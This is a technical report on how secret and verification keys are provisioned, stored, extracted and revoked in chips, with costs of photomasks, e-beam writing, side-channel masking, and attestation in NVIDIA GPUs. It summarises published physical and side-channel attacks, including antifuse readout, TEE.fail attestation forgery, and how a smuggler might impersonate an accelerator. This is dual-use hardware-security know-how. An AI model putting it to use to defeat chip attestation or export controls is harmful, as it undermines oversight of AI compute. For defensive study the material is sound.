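In *The Curious Case of Trusted IC Provisioning in Untrusted Testing Facilities*, Ray, Deb Nath and colleagues (2021) examined how well chip authentication and design obfuscation, which includes logic locking, protect chips that receive their secrets through a root of trust. They concluded that both are inadequate when a dishonest test site colludes with the foundry, and that existing threat models had missed a series of such attacks. The secrets at risk include keys, firmware, configuration settings and debugging information.

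Authentication and logic locking can fail together. The foundry knows the circuit, and the OSAT has access to the HSM. By working together, they can imitate a chip well enough to pass authentication, and the HSM then sends the imitation everything a real chip would get, including the key that unlocks the logic. Logic locking therefore cannot make up for weak authentication if the unlocking key is sent over the channel that authentication is supposed to protect.

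Rekhi and colleagues rank such conspiracies on a scale from 0 to 10. For attacks on logic locking, they give the top score to collusion among the manufacturer, the tester, a user and the company that integrates the design. The manufacturer has experience with many designs, the tester has sample inputs with correct outputs, and the user has a working chip. They leave out the designer, who already has the unlocked design, and the provisioning site, which already has the keys, because neither needs to attack anything. That is true of a site that injects keys in plaintext, but an OSAT with a properly run HSM on its premises would first have to deceive the HSM. The scores only rank the groups, so a design house cannot tell from them how likely collusion is or how much to spend on preventing it.

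Two members of the 2021 team, Sandip Ray and Swarup Bhunia, later worked on a remedy. *PROTECTS* (2023) is a provisioning framework that treats both the foundry and the test site as untrustworthy and promises strong security guarantees. On a sample RISC-V chip, it increased area by 0.36 percent and power by 0.54 percent. Two years later, Ray and Bhunia also worked on CITADEL, which still starts from a trusted HSM. Raj and colleagues say PROTECTS covers only a small part of what CITADEL does, namely the communication when a chip is new.

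In a processor made of several dies, or chiplets, the chiplets could also check one another. *AuthenTree* (2025) proposes that several chiplets jointly authenticate the others, so that no single one is the root of trust. They would use secure multi-party computation, in which participants calculate a shared result without revealing their private inputs. This would help most if different foundries made the chiplets, because a foundry that made all of them would know all their circuits.

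A design house that trusts none of these protocols can wait for delivery and certify the chips at its own site. It then knows that the chips are physical objects, and it can open a sample and compare the circuit with the layout. The OSAT has no part in this certification, but the design house must run another test line.

The table shows whether each method would prevent an imitation chip from obtaining certificates and secrets. It assumes that the HSM is honest and does not cover altered circuits, since a chip with a hidden leak could pass any of these checks. In EPIC, CSST and POCA, the foundry may run some of the tests or send the requests itself, so it can attempt an imitation without the OSAT's help.

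| Method | Dishonest OSAT | Dishonest foundry | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan's hidden function | Yes, if the OSAT cannot work out the function | Yes, unless the foundry also runs final test | No |
| Intel's fuse attestation | Yes, if the OSAT cannot find the global key | Yes, unless the foundry also runs the key-provisioning step | No, and they can copy real chips' keys |
| EPIC | Yes, if only the foundry can sign requests | No | No |
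| CSST | Yes, without the layout | Probably not | Probably not |
| POCA, as used in SAP | Yes, without the layout | Only if no imitation can meet the deadline | Only if no imitation can meet the deadline |
| CITADEL | Only if the HSM can recognise a real chip | Only if the HSM can recognise a real chip | Only if the HSM can recognise a real chip |
| PROTECTS | Designed to | Designed to | Designed to, but CITADEL's later reliance on a trusted HSM is a reason for caution |

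## Keys fixed in the photomasks and what separate masks cost

Intel's fuse-attestation scheme relies on a key in the chip's metal wiring. Any design house can add such a key, because the photomasks already determine where every wire goes. The key adds almost nothing to the cost of a chip, and software can't change it. But a photomask prints the same pattern on every wafer, so a design house that wants different keys in different chips has to pay for different photomasks.

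### How a mask stores a value

Mask ROM is memory that gets its contents from a mask. *Two dies in one package* (2021), an account of opening up an old memory chip, shows individual bits under a microscope. The mask leaves a thin spot in an insulating layer wherever there should be a transistor, and each transistor represents a 1.

In a newer chip, designers can store the key in vias, the small vertical connections between two metal layers. They place vias at only some of the positions in a grid. A via might connect its wire to ground, which the circuit reads as 0, while a wire without a via stays at the supply voltage and reads as 1. A 256-bit key takes 256 positions, and mask ROM can hold far more than that. The startup Taalas stores whole AI models in it, with 8 billion parameters on the hardwired part of its current chip, according to The Next Platform (2026).

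The foundry's lithography machine projects the mask's image onto one part of the wafer after another, printing the same pattern each time. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Can directed electron writing change the security equation?*, David Lam, chairman of the equipment maker Multibeam, compares this to a cookie cutter. Small chips are a partial exception, because a mask can hold many copies of the chip and each copy could have its own key value at no extra cost. One exposure covers at most about 26 by 33 millimetres, enough for 30 copies of a chip that measures 5 by 5 millimetres. A large AI accelerator die fills almost all of that area, so its mask has room for only one copy.

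### A poor place for secrets

A secret in the mask is a class key, shared by every chip made from that mask. The foundry knows it, as does anyone else with the layout, including the mask shop, which may be a separate company. Any buyer can also open a chip and read the pattern. With modern feature sizes this requires an electron microscope and careful removal of the upper layers, but an attacker who does it once has the key for all the chips.

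A verification key has none of these problems, because it is public and the matching private key never enters the factory. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, hardwires public keys for licence checks and argues that this leaves less room for accidental or deliberate misconfiguration than writing them into antifuses after manufacturing.

To change the key in a finished chip, an attacker would have to cut or add connections with a focused ion beam, and repeat the work on every other chip. The foundry could more easily alter the mask. If it replaced the key, the design house would discover the fraud when the first chip rejected its firmware. If it added a second key next to the real one, the chip would pass every ordinary test and also run the foundry's firmware. To find the extra key, the design house would have to compare a sample chip with the layout.

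### What masks cost

Foundries do not publish their mask prices, so the available figures come from analysts, engineers and research papers. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) gives $2–3 million for a full mask set at 28 nanometres, a mature process. That agrees with the $2 million that AMD's chief technology officer quoted in 2016, according to Baas's *Photomasks*. *Photomasks* also lists $4 million for 14 or 16 nanometres and $8–10 million for 7 nanometres.

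Estimates for the most advanced processes vary more:

- SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*, written in mid-2022, puts a 7-nanometre set above $10 million and expects sets at 3 nanometres to approach $40 million.
- *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) puts more than 200 different sets at $6 billion, or up to $30 million each.
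- In Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*, the lithographer Harry Levinson uses a figure of $10–20 million for a complex logic chip, whose design may cost hundreds of millions.

Mask set prices fall as a process gets older. A panellist from the mask maker Photronics recalls in the same discussion that 45-nanometre sets cost over $1 million when new and far less now.

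Prices for a single mask are harder to find. A 2017 industry survey found an average of 76 masks per set for processes from 7 to just under 11 nanometres, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey*. A $10 million set of that size would average about $130,000 per mask. Assuming a 28-nanometre set has about 50 masks, the average there is about $50,000. Within a set, masks for the finest layers cost several times as much as masks for the coarse ones.

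Chipmakers print the finest layers of recent chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which requires special masks. A 2017 cost model from EUV Litho uses prices from $350,000 to $600,000 per EUV mask as inputs, but these figures are old and are not quotations. EUV masks wear out sooner than optical ones. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, an engineer from the memory maker Micron says the company needs duplicates to keep its machines running while it cleans and inspects the originals. A key in an EUV layer could therefore require two masks per batch.

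This is a good reason to put the key in an upper metal layer, where the features are larger and an optical mask is enough. Larger features are also easier to alter with an ion beam, but altering thousands of chips one at a time would still be slow.

### Changing one mask instead of all of them

Changing the key leaves the transistors and nearly all the wiring the same, so the foundry can reuse every mask except the one with the key. Chip designers already fix faults by replacing only some of the masks. Siemens, which sells design software, recommends changing only the metal layers, rather than the transistors, to save on masks. Design & Reuse describes ready-made cells whose function an engineer can change by altering only metal and vias.

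Taalas's business relies on the same saving. According to an EE Times article quoted in the forum thread *An ASIC is custom silicon, no?*, the company changes two masks to adapt its chip to a different AI model.

Commenters on SemiAnalysis disagree about how much a partial revision saves. One points out that a correction normally leaves 99 percent of a mask unchanged, and that most of the expense comes from checking the first set. Another replies that the lower metal layers of advanced chips need such fine masks that a revision costs nearly as much as a new set. Both can be right about repairs, because a repair may change many of the lower layers. A planned key changes only one layer, and the designers can choose one with a cheap mask.

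The design house still has to check the changed layer. Its software confirms that the new pattern follows the foundry's rules, calculates the small corrections that make the pattern print properly, and compares the result with the intended key. The designers can automate most of this if they have made sure that the rules allow every combination of vias. The test program also needs the new value, and firmware for the batch needs a signature from the matching private key. A mistyped key in the mask is expensive because every chip in the batch will reject its own firmware.

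The delay depends on when the design house orders the mask. In the 2017 survey, a mask took about 12 days to make at 10 and 7 nanometres and 6 days at 28. Masks ordered with the first set should therefore delay production very little. Replacing a key later takes longer, because new wafers have to go through the foundry and the packaging plant. SemiAnalysis estimates that an ordinary revision takes a few months. The foundry can shorten the wait by keeping a stock of wafers processed only up to the layer with the key.

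A design house can change a key at almost no extra cost when a chip revision already replaces the mask that encodes it. Intel had gone through 12 versions of its Sapphire Rapids server processor by mid-2022 because of design faults, and each version needed at least some new masks.

### The cost of separate keys

If each batch of chips has its own key, the formula is

extra cost per chip = changed masks × price per mask ÷ chips per key batch

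If one mask is assumed to cost $500,000 and each batch needs its own, the mask adds $50 per chip in a batch of 10,000 and $5,000 per chip in a batch of 100. The table shows the same calculation with the prices above.

| What changes | Price | Batch of 100 | Batch of 10,000 | Batch of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average 28 nm mask | $50,000 | $500 | $5 | $0.50 |
| One average 7 nm mask | $130,000 | $1,300 | $13 | $1.30 |
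| One EUV mask, low estimate | $350,000 | $3,500 | $35 | $3.50 |
| One EUV mask, high estimate | $600,000 | $6,000 | $60 | $6 |
| A full 28 nm set | $2.5 million | $25,000 | $250 | $25 |
| A full 3 nm set | $40 million | $400,000 | $4,000 | $400 |

Batches of 100 are also awkward to make because foundries usually move wafers in lots of 25. At 48 working dies per wafer, as in the earlier yield example, one lot gives 1,200 accelerators. At $500,000 per mask, a separate key for every lot would add $417 to the cost of each chip.

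Fuses are much cheaper. With the tester costs assumed earlier, ten seconds of provisioning costs 28 cents for a chip tested alone, and burning one key takes only part of that time. A $500,000 mask would have to serve about 1.8 million chips to bring its cost per chip down to 28 cents, and a $50,000 mask would have to serve about 180,000. Fuses also allow every chip to have a different key, which would require an unaffordable number of masks. Separate masks are worth considering only for verification keys, and only if the design house does not trust the company that burns the fuses.

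### How many chips should share a verification key?

The more chips accept one verification key, the more damage a thief can do with the matching private key. Suppose a design house orders a million accelerators. The first mask is part of the original set, and each extra mask costs $500,000.

| Verification keys | Extra masks | Extra cost per chip | Chips exposed if one private key leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
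| 1 | 0 | $0 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 9 | $4.50 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 99 | $49.50 | 10,000 |

For an accelerator that sells for $30,000, even 100 keys would add less than 0.2 percent to the price. Petrie therefore recommends different keys for different batches. This helps only if the private keys are also stored separately. If all 100 are in one HSM, an intruder who gains control of it can sign for every batch. The design house also has to sign each firmware update 100 times, and a data centre with chips from several batches has to install the right version on each chip.

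Another approach is to put several verification keys in one mask and use fuses to disable any that leak. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* describes an earlier OpenTitan design with room for eight keys in three roles. Test keys work only while the chip is in an unlocked test state or under repair, development keys only in the development state, and production keys in every state. The factory can permanently disable a key by using the byte of OTP memory assigned to it. Open Secura, an open-source chip project from Google, saves space by storing only short key identifiers in the ROM. The firmware image supplies the full key, and the chip checks that it matches a listed identifier. Later software can disable a key on the list but cannot add one.

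This method needs only one mask, but a stolen private key works on all the chips until someone burns the fuses, which an owner who wants to run unauthorised firmware will not do. With separate masks, a stolen key works on only some of the chips, even if they never receive another update.

A design house could get most of both advantages by putting hashes of 100 public keys, about 3 kilobytes, in one mask. At final test, the OSAT would burn fuses to disable every key except the one or two meant for that batch. If the OSAT skipped this step, the chip would accept all 100 keys, but the OSAT could not add a key of its own. The design house could detect this by having each chip include its fuse settings in its attestation. For most designs, this seems better than paying for 99 more masks.

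OpenTitan has since moved its verification keys out of the ROM. Its *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* explains that the factory now writes the keys into fuses so that the chip's maker can give each product different keys, replace keys in later production, and provision a large customer's keys. The fuses have space for four elliptic-curve keys and four keys for SLH-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The keys and a hash of the whole block occupy 464 bytes.

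The permanent code checks the hash before it uses the keys. This protects against damaged fuses and attackers who burn a few more bits to weaken a key. It would not stop an OSAT from writing its own key and a matching hash at the start. OpenTitan gains flexibility by not fixing the keys in the mask, but it now has to check what the factory wrote.

### Writing a different value on each chip

An electron beam can draw a pattern on a wafer without a mask. A computer steers the beam, so every chip can have different vias. The foundry takes the wafer off the normal line just before making the chosen layer. It coats the wafer with a material that reacts to electrons, writes the pattern, develops and etches it, and returns the wafer to the line. Lam said that customers preferred to do this at the first or second layer of vias, deep inside the chip.

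Speed has always been the obstacle, because a beam has to draw every feature while an optical machine exposes a whole field at once. Mapper Lithography, a Dutch company founded in 2000, tried to solve this by using many beams in parallel. Its prototype had 66,738 beams, in 49 groups of 1,362, according to CEA's *Marked e-beam lithography*. In 2018, Mapper and Leti, a French electronics research institute within CEA, announced that they had used it to write individual security codes into the metal connections of chips. The machine worked with a standard 40-nanometre process and could be adapted to 28 nanometres. A circuit could read the code but not change it, and several manufacturers were discussing tests, according to Minatec's *Chips individually encrypted during fabrication* (2018).

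Mapper's machines process around one wafer per hour, according to abstracts published by the optics society SPIE. *Going Maskless Brings Benefits* (Hogan, 2020) reports that 60 wafers per hour is standard in chip production. In one test, Mapper's prototype exposed 100 squares of 5 by 5 millimetres in less than an hour. These squares cover only about 3.5 percent of a 300-millimetre wafer, but a key needs far less area.

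One wafer per hour is a manageable rate for AI accelerators. With 48 good dies per wafer, a million accelerators need about 20,800 wafers, which three machines running almost continuously could write in a year. At an assumed $1,000 per machine-hour, this would cost about $21 per chip, compared with $50 per chip for a $500,000 mask used for 10,000 chips. It would also give each chip its own value, though fuses could do that for cents. The machine was not precise enough for the finest layers of a current accelerator, but it could perhaps have written the key in one of the coarser upper layers.

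Before it could find out, Mapper went bankrupt at the end of 2018, as Innovation Origins' *ASML rescues Mapper Delft for further innovation in the Netherlands* reports. In January 2019, ASML, the largest maker of lithography machines, agreed to buy Mapper's intellectual property and planned to hire most of its employees (ASML, 2019). ASML's chief executive said the company used electron beams differently from Mapper.

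Multibeam, Lam's company in California, has lasted longer. Its machine has an array of electron columns, each about the size of a highlighter, that write independently while the wafer moves beneath them. Lam told Semiconductor Engineering that a few machines would be enough for a production line, but gave no figure for wafers per hour. In 2020 he said the tool would soon be ready and that customers could add modules to reach any throughput they needed. Synopsys, whose software prepares the patterns, has since described a production-ready system, emphasising that customers don't have to wait for masks and can try several designs on one wafer. Security codes no longer seem to be the main selling point.

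### Who has the database?

Lam favors electron beams because, he says, most companies outsource the burning of fuses, which exposes the secrets. But the electron-beam machine he describes follows a "security database" that lists what to write on each chip. If those values are secret keys, the foundry has a file containing all of them, much like the key files that thieves wanted from SIM card makers, so the design house has moved the risk from the OSAT to the foundry.

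UniqIC, a joint venture between Mapper and the security company Irdeto, had the same problem. According to eeNews Europe's *Dutch collaboration aims to bring secure ICs and support to market*, UniqIC's method was to write codes directly from a computer database. In a patent on the technique, *Secure permanent integrated circuit personalization*, the system can also generate the values as it writes them. The design house then never has to send a file, and the machine could delete each value after use, but the design house would have to trust the foundry to run the machine that way.

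Even if the database were deleted, the foundry could photograph the key with the microscopes it uses to inspect wafers, because the key is visible in the vias until the next layer covers them. A later owner could open the chip to read the key. Lam points out that this would destroy the chip and reveal only one key, since each chip has a different number. Losing an identity key is still serious, because the attacker can keep using the copy after the chip is destroyed.

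Electron-beam writing is better suited to values that can be public. *Multicolumn e-beam lithography (MEBL) for IC traceability* (Lam, 2020) concentrates on an identifier that lets a buyer trace a chip's origin. A leaked list of identifiers does little harm, and a thief cannot change a chip's identifier to hide where it came from. But an emulator can repeat the identifier, so the chip also needs an identity key.

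## Keeping, revoking and replacing keys after the factory

Even if a key is provisioned securely, someone can later read it out of the finished chip. The chip's owner can run the chip for months, open it in a laboratory, and practise the attack beforehand on identical chips.

### Reading a chip that is switched off

OTP memory can use metal fuses, silicide fuses or antifuses. Programming melts a thin wire in a metal fuse, displaces a metal-rich film in a silicide fuse, and punctures an insulating layer in an antifuse so that current can flow. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor et al., 2025) compares how easily an attacker can read each type. Blown metal and silicide fuses are visible under an electron microscope once the layers above them are removed. An ordinary electron microscope cannot show the puncture in a modern antifuse because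 the insulator is only about a nanometre thick. Imaging the cells one by one with a stronger microscope would cost over half a million dollars for a 256-bit key. Vendors have advertised antifuses as practically unreadable.

Zonenberg and colleagues showed that this was wrong for the RP2350, a 40-nanometre microcontroller from Raspberry Pi. Once they knew how the memory was laid out, they needed one target chip, a day of preparation and a few hours on an ion-beam microscope. A university laboratory rents one out for about $400 an hour with an operator, so extracting one key costs thousands of dollars rather than hundreds of thousands. Their method shows only whether at least one cell in each pair is programmed, but that is enough if the other half of the memory page is empty. They expect other antifuses to have the same weakness, though they tested only this one.

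A PUF has no stored value for an attacker to photograph. According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), nobody can currently measure a powered-down PUF well enough to predict its behaviour. But the chip has to switch on to use the key, and its SRAM then holds the start-up pattern. In *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues show that a laser can read out a microcontroller's pattern. They also report that an attacker can remove up to 99 percent of a chip's thickness without changing the pattern, so an SRAM PUF provides little of the tamper evidence that vendors claim. The microcontroller was made on a 180-nanometre process, and the much smaller cells of an AI accelerator would be harder to read.

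| Where the key is | What an owner with a laboratory might learn | Must the chip be running? |
|---|---|---|
| Photomask pattern | The key of every chip made from that mask | No |
| Metal or silicide fuses | Everything stored in them | No |
| Antifuses | All or part of what they store | No |
| SRAM PUF | The pattern, while it is in the SRAM | Yes |

An attacker can also extract a secret without attacking the storage cells themselves. In *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, Raspberry Pi announced a revised chip that fixed several flaws, but not the antifuse readout. In September 2026, the security laboratory Ledger Donjon recovered a secret from the revised chip's OTP memory with about $250,000 of equipment. Better antifuses would not have prevented this attack, which, according to Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026),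 extracted the secret through debugging functions that were supposed to be permanently off.

Zonenberg and colleagues advise designers to assume that an attacker can read any memory. Encrypting the stored data with a circuit hidden among millions of other gates makes an attack harder. They consider it more effective to give each chip its own key, or to use public-key cryptography, so that the memory holds no valuable long-lived secret.

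### Losing one key or a whole generation's

Intel's SGX and TDX run software in encrypted memory that even the server's operator is not supposed to be able to read. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to recover the attestation key of a server that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. They could then sign false attestation reports on any computer. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran AI software without protection while it appeared to pass NVIDIA's checks.

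The key leaked through memory traffic while the processor was using it, so more secure fuses would have made no difference. According to Intel, its memory encryption is not designed to prevent such attacks. In a statement on two earlier attacks of this kind, Intel advised anyone who relies on a processor to understand how well its surroundings are physically protected. A company renting servers from a trusted cloud provider can follow this advice, but an inspector checking a government's own data centre cannot, because the government suspected of cheating provides the physical protection.

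An attacker may not need the key. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how researchers changed the recorded measurement of a virtual machine, which could let a machine under an attacker's control pass as a trusted one. The signature would be genuine, so replacing the key would not fix the problem.

A third case involves a class key. Each Intel processor with SGX has its own root key for attestation. In August 2024, a researcher at the security company Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted one from a low-end processor (Mithril Security, *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*). Intel (2024) replied that the key was still encrypted and that breaking the encryption would affect only that one system. On 31 March 2026, a researcher at the same company reported extracting the Global Wrapping Key, the class key that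 decrypts these root keys. Intel (2026) said the problem was limited to two related processor families, Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh, and that the researcher's test machines lacked recommended protections.

If the report is correct, an attacker can decrypt the device key of any other processor in the affected families, but must first extract the encrypted key from that processor. Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* describes a similar design in Intel's management subsystem, where one key encrypts the fuses of a whole chip generation. A class key used this way is an extra layer of protection, and if it leaks, each chip has only its other defences.

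A class key that serves as the chips' identity is much more dangerous to lose. Suppose it costs $5,000 to read a key. Impersonating 1,000 accelerators would cost $5 million if they have separate keys, but only $5,000 if they share one. Someone who has smuggled an accelerator abroad and wants to use a copy of its key at home to answer location checks also needs a method that leaves the accelerator working. Cutting into the antifuses destroys the accelerator, but the attack on Intel's memory traffic does not require opening the processor.

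### Splitting secrets into random shares

A chip's power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the bits it processes. By recording them during thousands of computations, an attacker may be able to work out a key without opening the chip. Side-channel masking, which has nothing to do with photomasks, makes these recordings less informative. The chip splits each secret bit *x* into *n* shares:

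*x* = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *x*ₙ

It picks all but one of the shares at random and calculates the last one so that the equation holds. Anyone who knows only *n* − 1 shares learns nothing about *x*. An attacker has to combine information about all *n* shares, and if the recordings are noisy, each added share greatly increases the number of recordings needed.

Linear steps are cheap. To compute *x* ⊕ *y*, the chip combines each share of *x* with the matching share of *y*, which takes *n* operations. A non-linear step such as AND needs every share of *x* to meet every share of *y*, which takes *n*² operations. With two shares,

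*xy* = *x*₁*y*₁ ⊕ *x*₁*y*₂ ⊕ *x*₂*y*₁ ⊕ *x*₂*y*₂

The chip cannot simply add the first two terms, because *x*₁*y*₁ ⊕ *x*₁*y*₂ equals *x*₁*y*, which depends on the real value of *y*. It therefore draws a fresh random bit *r* and computes the two shares of the result as

*z*₁ = *x*₁*y*₁ ⊕ (*x*₁*y*₂ ⊕ *r*)
*z*₂ = *x*₂*y*₂ ⊕ (*x*₂*y*₁ ⊕ *r*)

The two copies of *r* cancel when the shares come together. With *n* shares, each AND needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 fresh random bits.

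The AES cipher's only non-linear step is a table lookup, which a compact circuit can do with 32 ANDs. Encrypting one block with a 128-bit key takes 200 lookups, or 6,400 ANDs, including those that prepare the key for each round.

| Shares | AND operations per block | Random bits per block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no masking) | 6,400 | 0 |
| 2 | 25,600 | 6,400 |
| 3 | 57,600 | 19,200 |
| 4 | 102,400 | 38,400 |

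At 50,000 raw bits per second, OpenTitan's noise source could supply enough random bits for only about eight blocks per second with two shares. A chip therefore has to expand a random seed with a fast generator, which takes up more area.

Amir Moradi and colleagues published a small AES core in 2011, both with and without masking. The unmasked core had the area of 2,400 simple gates and took 226 clock cycles per block. The masked core had the area of about 11,100 gates, took 266 cycles, and used 48 random bits per lookup. Masking more than quadrupled the area but added only about 35,000 transistors, which is negligible on an AI accelerator with tens of billions. Post-quantum signatures are harder to mask because they mix bit operations with ordinary arithmetic, and the chip has to convert its shares between the two.

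For an expensive chip, the bigger cost is checking that the masking works. The proof that *n* − 1 shares reveal nothing assumes that the circuit never combines shares by accident. In a real chip, neighbouring wires affect each other, and signals arrive at slightly different times, so a gate's output may briefly depend on several shares at once. Design software can also cause a leak, because it may simplify the circuit by removing *r*, which appears twice and cancels out. Changing the layout or manufacturing process can bring these faults back, so a good result for one chip does not carry over to the next design.

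A common test compares the chip's power use for a fixed input with its power use for random inputs. At each moment in the computation, engineers calculate

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*v*₁/*N*₁ + *v*₂/*N*₂)

where *m* is the average, *v* the variance and *N* the number of recordings in each group. A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 usually counts as a leak. A pass means only that this many recordings did not reveal one. If a test campaign is assumed to cost $500,000, it adds 50 cents per chip for a million chips but $50 per chip for 10,000. A leak found in finished silicon may also require new photomasks. Outsiders can do some of the testing: Raspberry Pi offered $20,000 for a practical side-channel attack on its hardened AES software.

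Masking does not help if the attacker can see all the shares at once. In *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Khalaj Monfared and colleagues (2025) froze programmable chips mid-computation and recovered secret bits from a single measurement. The clock and voltage sensors they tested did not respond in time. Their attacker had physical access and had practised on a similar device, as a data centre owner could. The chips used a 28-nanometre process, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on a current accelerator.

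### Revoking a leaked key

When a key leaks, the manufacturer can add the key's certificate to a revocation list. This works well for a single device key, because only one chip stops passing its checks. After TEE.fail, Intel updated its lists and asked verifiers to download versions issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025. The sample verification program supplied with the researchers' demonstration used an old copy of the list, so it kept accepting the forged reports.

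A verifier that downloads the revocation list once a day may accept a revoked key for up to a day. It could reject every chip whenever its list is out of date, but then a failure at the manufacturer's server would interrupt attestation everywhere. The chip itself checks licences, so for these the list also has to reach the chip, and a dishonest owner can prevent that.

Revocation also depends on someone noticing the theft. Intel knew about this key because the researchers had built a public bot that signed fake reports with it, but a real thief would have kept quiet.

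As with KT's femtocells, revoking a class key also cuts off genuine devices. Keystone plans to destroy 18,835 hardware wallets after hackers stole the key that proves its wallets are genuine, according to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026).

### New keys after a firmware update

If the leak came from faulty firmware, the chip may be able to replace the key itself. The Device Identifier Composition Engine, or DICE, is an industry standard for doing this. The chip starts with a device secret *U* and calculates a new secret for each layer of firmware:

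*s*₁ = KDF(*U*, H(*f*₁))
*s*₂ = KDF(*s*₁, H(*f*₂))

Here *f*₁ is the first replaceable firmware, *f*₂ is the next layer, H is a hash function and KDF is a key derivation function. Permanent code in the chip computes *s*₁ and then blocks access to *U* until the next restart. The first layer computes *s*₂ and erases *s*₁ before starting the second layer. Each layer can derive a key pair from its own secret.

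Suppose a fault in *f*₂ exposes *s*₂. The corrected firmware has a different hash, so after the update the chip derives a new *s*₂, which the attacker cannot calculate without *s*₁. But the old firmware would still produce the old secret, so verifiers have to reject reports that name the old version, and the chip should refuse to reinstall it.

The new key needs a certificate, which the layer below can sign without involving the factory. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes this in BlueField-3, a network processor. The factory stores one certificate in write-protected memory. Each time the chip starts, it creates two more and keeps them in temporary memory. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware, and the other a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The private key for the last certificate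 signs the chip's measurements.

Designs in which the factory certificate covers a key derived from *f*₁ are harder to repair, because updating *f*₁ changes that key and the certificate no longer matches. A deeper key that does not depend on firmware could sign the new key. Otherwise, a manufacturer that kept a copy of *U* could calculate the new public key and certify it without contacting the chip, but it would have to guard a database of every chip's deepest secret.

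An owner can also install a new identity. In OpenTitan's scheme, the owner replaces the verification keys for its part of the firmware, then checks the chip's factory certificate and issues its own certificate. The chip's attestations then lead back to the owner's certificate instead of the manufacturer's. The owner can repeat this process if its certificate-signing key leaks. The process does not help if someone has copied the factory identity, because the new certificate depends on that identity.

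### When the deepest secret leaks

Anyone who learns *U* can repeat the calculation for any future firmware, because firmware hashes are not secret. Intel's management subsystem includes a security version number in its calculation, so an update normally renews the derived keys. Positive Technologies points out that renewing them does not help once an attacker has the decrypted root keys, and that the affected platform cannot recover.

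A PUF also cannot be made secure again once someone has copied its start-up pattern. But if only the key derived from that pattern has leaked, the chip can hash the pattern with a new number to get an unrelated key.

A designer could reserve OTP memory for a second root secret, which the chip would generate with its TRNG if the first one leaked. The original design has to include this space because, as Medam and Bruce (2026) note in *Automotive HSMs*, root keys in car chips often cannot be changed after manufacture, and limited secure memory and fixed key slots restrict what carmakers can replace.

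The replacement secret also needs a new certificate. The chip can no longer prove its identity remotely, because whoever stole the first secret can give the same answers, so an inspector would have to watch the chip generate the new one, as with a key made at first use. Replacing the secret is worthwhile only if the manufacturer has closed the route through which the first one leaked. If the flaw is in the circuit, the same attacker can extract the second secret too, and the remaining option is to revoke the chip's certificate and replace the chip.

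## Identity keys in today's AI accelerators

NVIDIA's current data-centre GPUs leave the factory with a certified identity key. The company introduced these keys with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, to support confidential computing. In this mode, the GPU encrypts its traffic to and from the rest of the server so that the server's operator can't read a customer's data. Plans to track exported chips would use the same kind of key to guard against the chip's owner instead.

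### What NVIDIA has disclosed

In its white paper on the H100, NVIDIA says that each GPU has a unique elliptic-curve key pair. NVIDIA burns the private key into fuses, keeps the public key, and says it destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacturing. A verifier can get the matching certificate from the GPU or from an online service, using an identifier embedded in the chip.

The remark about copies is the best public clue to how the key gets into the H100. A chip that generates its own key and never exports it leaves no copies to destroy, so the remark suggests that the H100's key exists outside the chip for a time, as in key injection. But the wording may just be imprecise. NVIDIA does not say where the key is created, which company runs the equipment, or how anyone confirms that the copies are gone. Buyers have to trust NVIDIA on these points, much as Estonia trusted Gemalto.

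*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a fused key in the newer Blackwell generation too. It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats the system is meant to withstand. That is reasonable for a customer who rents GPUs from a reputable cloud company, but it means NVIDIA does not promise that the key is safe from an owner with laboratory equipment.

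### From the fused key to a signed report

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (MLSys 2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked out much of what happens after the chip leaves the factory. Most of NVIDIA's firmware is closed, so they added monitoring code to the open parts of its driver, extracted certificates and reports from an H100, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. The GPU builds its attestation as follows.

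1. Permanent code in the GPU starts first, and the GPU authenticates the first replaceable firmware before running it.
2. The GPU mixes a fused secret with measurements of the firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. NVIDIA's white paper adds that the GPU repeats this at every full reset.
3. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
4. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. The attestation and device identity certificates come from the GPU, and the provisioner, model and root certificates come from the driver. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver.
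5. The verifier asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.
6. The GPU signs a report with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The verifier compares them with reference values from NVIDIA.

The second key serves the same purpose as the derived keys in DICE, which is to give new firmware a new attestation key without returning the chip to the factory. Someone who copies the identity key can still generate an attestation key, certify it with the identity key, and sign any measurements they like.

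The GPU also needs keys to encrypt its traffic. The driver and the GPU agree on a new master secret for each session, and Gu and colleagues list 44 keys that an H100 derives from it. These keys did not exist when the GPU was made, so nobody in the factory could have copied them. But someone with the identity key could pose as the GPU when the session begins and agree on session keys with the driver.

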